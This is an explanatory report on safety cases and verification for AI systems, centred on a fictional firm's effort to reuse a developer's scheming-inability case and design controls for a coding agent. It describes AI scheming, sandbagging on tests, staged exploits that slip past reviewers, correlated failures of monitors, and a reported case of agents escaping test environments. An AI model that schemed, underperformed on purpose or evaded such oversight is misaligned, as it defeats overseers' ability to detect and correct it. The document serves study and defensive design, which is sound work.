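These objections apply much more to the 2024 plan than to ARIA's present one, because a firewall's specification concerns messages and its world model is mostly a model of a computer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, makes a similarly modest claim, that formal verification can't remove every risk but that securing only the parts engineers can define formally would still leave an AI system much less to exploit.

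### Cheap proofs and difficult specifications

For decades, the main practical objection to verifying programs was the effort it took. Donaldson quotes a 1979 critique by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who thought that a fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program if it would never change. Real programs do change, and they saw no reason why the new version should be easier to verify than the old one. The seL4 team later had some experience of this when re-verification after adding a single feature took about a person-year. The problem is worse for larger systems, since one study of verification projects suggests that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved.

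AI has weakened this objection considerably. Donaldson had largely given up formal methods for random testing because formal methods would not scale. He dates the change to the models of late 2025, one of which helped him quickly complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs that he had never used. A small conventional program checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a specialist's account of building systems with a team of AI agents, concludes that when AI writes code so quickly, machine-checked proof becomes essential to productivity rather than an overhead. It warns that one expert's experience may not generalise.

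In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a defender of the approach cited experts who expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a doctorate. That forecast has held up well. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* lists several large formal works by AI systems, including a verified 91,000-line library on the gaps between prime numbers and a 986,000-line economics collection written by language models. Another AI system, working on its own, found a new bound for a long-standing problem about the zeta function, and the result has a formal version in Lean.

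The economics collection is about twice as long as the proof for seL4, even by Fisher and colleagues' count, so length alone is now a much weaker reason to think a system cannot be verified. But a proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove, and software rarely comes with one. Fisher and colleagues attribute part of the difference in effort between CompCert and seL4 to how hard each was to specify. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves like the program it received, but the correct behaviour of a microkernel can't be described so briefly. A power grid or a hospital would be harder still to specify.

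AI can help write specifications, but a proof checker can't determine whether a specification expresses what people wanted. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when language models translate ordinary language into formal rules, the results are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a rule gives false assurance. For example, an engineer might want a firewall to accept only messages from the water company's own pumping stations, and an AI system might translate this as "every accepted message carries a valid key". Another agent could correctly prove that the firewall obeys this rule, but someone with a stolen key could still get messages through.

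Rules about single steps may also fail to produce the result people want. The survey describes a study of agents that handle transactions, in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to tasks being completed safely.

As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects people to have to place their trust mainly in specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme aims to help them check these. The tools would look for unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and present them to a person who can judge whether the specification still makes sense. How much the agents can help depends on their reliability, because the checker will reject a faulty proof, but a mistake in a specification may go unnoticed unless someone reads it carefully.

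Some of these decisions are not technical. A limit on the probability of a burst main depends on how much risk a town should accept, and at what price, so ARIA is also funding research on how the people affected could take part in such decisions. Another open problem is how to give a regulator or customer outside the organization that produced a proof good reason to believe that it applies to the system they have, and not to some other version.

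## Reusing a model developer's safety case in another company's product

A company that builds a product from bought parts has to show that the whole product is safe. Suppliers of safety-related parts for cars, railways and industrial machines therefore tell buyers the conditions under which each part is safe to use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to treat an AI model the same way.

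RobotCorp is a fictional firm whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants the programmers to use a coding agent that runs on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp already has an adequate safety case for code that people write, so its safety team has to consider only the risks the agent adds. One is *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that the company doesn't share. DeepMind had published a safety case about scheming for this model in 2025. Four people spent 12 weeks playing RobotCorp's experts and managers to find out how much of that safety case the firm could use.

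### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the charity's agent never emails one donor's details to another". Evidence, such as a test log or a proof, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim.

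Most arguments either split a claim into parts or replace it with one that is easier to check. Each step needs a justification, called a *warrant*. If the charity replaces "the agent never leaks" with "the agent did not leak in 10,000 tests", the warrant is that the tests resemble real use. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it, such as the test donors having unusually tidy records.

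A component safety case covers one part and is written for people who will build that part into something larger. It resembles the contracts in the aircraft proof but also includes the evidence.

### What DeepMind had claimed

DeepMind's researchers argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming inside Google. They reasoned that to do so, it would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can (*stealth*) and have at least a basic grasp of its own circumstances (*situational awareness*). They gave it five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that it lacked the necessary abilities.

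This is an *inability* argument. The alternatives are a *control* argument, that safeguards would stop a scheming model, and an *alignment* argument, that the model would not try to scheme. An inability argument should suit a customer best, because a model that is unable to scheme at Google will also be unable to at RobotCorp.

But the stealth a model needs depends on who is watching it. DeepMind's researchers could assume that Google had good oversight, so Barrett and colleagues conclude that the researchers had really written a control case. RobotCorp can't rely on that case, because "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment".

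The safety case also addressed the wrong scale of harm for RobotCorp. DeepMind did not define "severe", which Barrett and colleagues take to mean more than $1 billion, but RobotCorp's limit is $10 million. Finally, the case had unresolved defeaters. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues had found many of them in an earlier study, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. For example, the human results that DeepMind used for comparison were noisy, and the comparison could go the other way on two of the five stealth tasks.

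### What RobotCorp could keep

| Part of DeepMind's case | What RobotCorp's team did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming will not cause severe harm inside Google | Wrote a new main claim | Different company, much lower limit on harm |
| A scheming model needs both stealth and situational awareness | Kept it as supporting argument, to delete later | Some routes to harm may need neither |
| Tests show that the model lacks these abilities | Kept it as supporting argument, to delete later | Weak evidence; the model might do better with other tools, or do badly on purpose |
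| Oversight works as well on AI agents as on employees | Withdrew it | Nobody had measured this |

So almost nothing from the developer's safety case carried over. The team kept some parts, but the conclusion they support no longer depends on them, and the team admits that keeping an argument it has described as flawed is incoherent.

RobotCorp's new main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the working life of every robot that contains the agent's code. The team assigned half of this risk to human malice and a quarter each to scheming and honest mistakes, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming.

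It then allotted the full 1 in 40,000 to scheming that harms people through the robots' code. That leaves nothing for a scheming agent that attacks RobotCorp's own systems, perhaps by diverting money to pay for computing power. This gap is easy to find because the numbers are written down. The team had not yet decided how to divide the 1 in 40,000, and it lists the missing derivation of the 1 in 10,000 as an open defeater.

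Comparing the case with British government guidance on disloyal employees revealed other gaps. The team had not considered that an agent might influence RobotCorp's staff, and it had left to a separate case the possibility of an agent helping an outsider get into the company's systems.

### Rebuilding the claim about oversight

The team withdrew DeepMind's assumption chiefly because it contained no quantity, so no measurement could count for or against it. There are also good reasons to doubt that oversight designed for employees will work on an AI agent. An agent can write code faster than people can read it, spread an exploit over several changes that each look harmless, and write persuasive explanations for the reviewers.

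The replacement does contain one. Testers plant harmful changes, and RobotCorp's review must catch at least a share *E* of them before they enter the product's code, without so many false alarms that programmers can't work. The team assumes an adversary who codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and knows the review process in full, but who can't alter the checking tools or the record of who asked for each change. There are five controls:

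- Every change must match an approved requirement or request, or the system blocks it.
- Several tools that work in different ways check each change, on computers that the agent can't alter.
- Another program examines all the agent's changes together, looking for exploits that it has assembled in stages.
- Two people review each safety-relevant change. The person who gave the agent the task can't be one of them, and neither reviewer sees the agent's explanation on first reading.
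- If someone confirms that the agent is scheming, RobotCorp suspends it and pulls its recent work out of every build for rechecking.

The check on the agent's whole history is meant to catch combinations of harmless-looking parts, but it has the least support of any of the controls. The team knows of no standard precedent for it, so nobody can yet say what share of staged exploits it should catch.

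This new approach removed four of the ten defeaters on the team's list for oversight. All four were reasons to doubt that a human reviewer can outwit the agent, and the new claim doesn't depend on that. Three others concerned timing. One is that the agent may improve during the three months, so any change to the model, harness or permissions now suspends the agent's right to add code until RobotCorp has tested it again. Another, which is harder to answer, is that suspending the agent does nothing about code in robots that customers already own. For those robots, RobotCorp would have to rely on audits, recalls and physical safeguards, such as limits on a robot's output that no software can override.

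Nobody has worked out how large *E* must be. If the review misses 1% of harmful changes, an agent that made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming nobody reacted to the failures. If RobotCorp suspended the agent at the first detection, the chance would fall to 1%, because the first attempt would have to succeed. The suspension rule therefore matters as much as the quality of the review. But the rule applies only once someone has confirmed scheming, and a good exploit looks like an honest mistake. Even at 1%, the physical safeguards would have to stop all but 1 in 400 of the changes that got through to meet the target of 1 in 40,000.

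RobotCorp has none of the evidence for these controls yet, so the team changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for building and testing them. Barrett and colleagues regard this as a success for their method, which is meant to reveal what a decision-maker doesn't understand. That seems fair, but RobotCorp is fictional, and the trial gives no evidence that the controls would work.

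### Three layers that miss the same cases

RobotCorp's target is plausible only if its safeguards fail independently. Suppose that the checking tools, the history check and the human reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all fail on the same changes, three layers are no better than one, and together they miss 10%. Each layer also misses 10% on its own in the two cases in between:

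| How the layers fail | Missed by all three |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% |
| 1% of changes defeat every layer; other failures are independent | 1.1% |
| 10% of changes are hard to spot: each layer misses 55% of these and 5% of the rest | 1.7% |
| On the same changes | 10% |

The 1% of changes that defeat every layer represent *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. The cause might be a power cut, or a mistake in a specification that every layer relies on. At RobotCorp, it might be the agent, because any checking tools it helped to write could all miss the same errors. The team therefore doesn't count such tools when it judges how diverse the checks are.

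The hard-to-spot changes need not share a cause. The layers fail independently on any given change, but a change that is hard for one layer to spot is also hard for the others. Eckhardt and Lee explained this effect in 1985 for versions of a program written by separate teams. Knight and Leveson observed something similar in an experiment published the next year, in which they ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

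RobotCorp could test for this by planting 1,000 harmful changes and running every layer on all of them, including those another layer already caught. In normal use, later layers never receive those changes, so RobotCorp can't measure the overlap from its ordinary records. Suppose the reviewers miss 100. If the tools fail independently of the reviewers, the tools will miss about 10 of those 100. With the hard-to-spot changes in the table, they will miss about 33. Comparing layers in pairs gives an answer sooner than counting the changes that all three miss, because independence predicts only one of those in 1,000.

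The result would apply only to changes like the planted ones. An agent that knew the review process would try exploits that are hard for every layer to catch. The team's plan for gathering evidence partly allows for this. A red team would learn which of its attempts had failed and try again, and a separate trial would compare reviewers who see the agent's explanation with reviewers who don't.

### What model developers do not supply

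RobotCorp's team had to do all this because it had no component safety case for the model. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier AI developers do not currently make such cases available to customers. They call this a major structural problem, since millions of other organizations build on the technology and each has to design and justify its own controls.

They want developers to supply three things that are normal in other safety-critical industries. The first is a statement of the conditions under which the model's safety claim holds, including what the customer must do. The second is an account of how the model can fail and how reliable it is. The third is a set of test results, tied to an exact version of the model, that customers can use to decide how capable an adversary to plan for.

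The most useful safety case would show that the model can't scheme, whatever oversight it is under, even if there is none. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can make this argument for the most capable models much longer, and cite the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face. A case showing that the model is aligned would also work, but they don't know of one.

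Developers might object that they can't foresee what customers will build, and that a list of ways a model fails would help attackers. Makers of car and railway parts can't foresee what their customers will build either, so they state their assumptions. The worry about attackers is more serious, though a developer could share the list under a confidentiality agreement.

A deeper obstacle is that the science may not be ready. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that others could verify or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A component safety case written today would have to rely largely on judgement to assess that risk.

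### Two proposals for modular evidence

Safety engineers have also criticised existing safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds significant limitations in how alignment researchers have borrowed from safety assurance. Two other 2026 works propose ways to make parts of a safety case reusable.

Lee and colleagues concentrate on the argument. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types, so that two companies that both write "robustness" can tell whether they mean the same thing. A *template* lays out the claims, arguments and evidence for a whole case, and a *pattern* is a smaller piece of reasoning for a recurring problem. One pattern is for systems where nobody knows the right answers, so the argument has to be that the new system is no worse than what it replaces. Another is for updates, which matter a great deal to a company like RobotCorp because the supplier may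 change the model without notice. They illustrate the approach with an AI system that a government uses to evaluate tenders. They also imagine a public registry of verified safety cases, which would be an obvious place for component cases.

A template lists what people have to argue, but it can't show whether the claims about the parts are enough to establish the claim about the whole. In RobotCorp's case, most of the missing work was checking this.

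Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, tries to automate that step. In this Composable Assurance Framework, each piece of evidence is a record with six fields: the property, a description, how someone measured it, the value, a link to the evidence, and the context in which it holds. The link includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact file, which prevents anyone from mistaking an old model's results for a new one's. Three rules combine the records, written *F*, when a process *T* changes or joins the components:

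- *Propagation*, *F*′ = *f*(*F*, *T*), updates a record when its component changes. A chatbot has 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and its owner adds 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The new value is the weighted average, (0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.
- *Aggregation*, *F*′ = *g*({*F*₁, …, *F*ₙ}, *T*), merges records from components that work side by side. Zhao's cautious version takes the lowest value, so two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 form a group with a score of 0.6.
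- *Dependency* makes one property conditional on others. "The chatbot is truthful" is valid only if its documents are accurate and its search tool finds the right ones.

None of these rules is safe to apply without further justification. The 92% average is correct for the document collection as a whole, but if customers ask mostly about the new topics, the accuracy they experience is closer to 80%.

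Using the lowest component score for the whole system is not always cautious either. Suppose that three models answer ten yes-or-no questions and the majority decides. Each model gets six right. If two models are wrong on each of six questions, the group gets only four right, which is worse than any of its members. As with the three safeguards, we can't tell from separate scores which cases each component fails on.

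Zhao's dependency rule for truthfulness omits the model that writes the answers. Accurate documents and a good search are necessary, but a model can still misreport their contents. The rule correctly withdraws the claim of truthfulness when either condition fails, but the sample code wrongly treats the claim as established when both hold.

Zhao evaluated the framework on one worked example, this chatbot, and describes it as a proof of concept. The example does not compare any value computed by the rules with one measured on the finished system, which is the test that would matter most. Monitoring finds the example's only fault after release, when the rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. The system then alerts the engineers and restores the previous version. This is useful but reactive, and the composition rules did not help predict the fault. The framework looks more valuable for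 tracking which evidence belongs to which version than for deriving the safety of a whole system.

### What outside reviewers could confirm about Anthropic's models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) may be the closest a leading developer has come to a component safety case. Its section on misalignment argues from eight claims that the risk of catastrophe is low. These include claims about inability (the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities), alignment (severe hidden misalignment is unlikely) and control (safeguards would probably reduce the harm from whatever misalignment exists). Another is that Anthropic has considered the right threats.

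METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed this section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

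Inability was the only one of the three kinds of argument that gave the conclusion much support, and it weakens as models improve. If the next model has strong covert abilities, the conclusion will have to depend on the claims that METR could not confirm.

The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

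METR got much more access for its November work on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore can't repeat the reasoning behind METR's judgement.

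A customer such as RobotCorp would have even less access. It also could not rely on a record of public use without a major incident, because nobody has that record before a release. Earlier in the year, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, METR based its confidence partly on several weeks of such use.

### Who owes evidence under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires model developers to give their customers some information. The Act assigns duties by role, and several apply before a product goes on sale.

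Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Google, must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. This duty began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's minimum list includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the form of its inputs and outputs, the tools needed to integrate it and the origin of its training data. It does not include safety test results. Providers of the most powerful models must test them for "systemic" risks and document the results, but they must provide that documentation to the EU's AI Office, not to customers.

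Stricter rules apply to *high-risk* AI systems, a category that includes systems for screening job applicants and some safety components of products such as medical devices. The company that sells the system under its own name is its provider. For AI built into a regulated product, that is normally the product's manufacturer. Before sale, the provider must assess the risks, test the system against measures chosen in advance, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment. Anyone who supplies a component for such a system must agree in writing to give the provider the information, technical access and help that it needs to comply. (Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.)

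That written agreement is the closest the Act comes to requiring a component safety case. A company could use it to demand the conditions of use and failure data that Barrett and colleagues want. But a 2026 amendment, part of the EU's "digital omnibus", postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

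The Act does require evidence about the combination if one company sells it as a high-risk system. The tests and the conformity assessment apply to the finished system. The documentation must explain how the system's software components feed into one another and how the system interacts with other hardware and software. The system must also be as resilient as possible to faults caused by its interaction with people or other systems.

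The Act doesn't specify how evidence about the parts should support a conclusion about the whole. For example, a provider may use backup systems to make its product more robust, but no provision explicitly requires it to show that the backups fail independently. When a customer connects two systems that different providers have assessed separately, the customer takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Otherwise, it mainly has to follow each system's instructions and monitor its use, and nobody has to assess the combination before it is used.

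RobotCorp's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, because it writes ordinary software and is not part of the robot. RobotCorp would still be responsible for the finished machine under EU machinery law, but its written request for Google's help would have no special backing from the AI Act.
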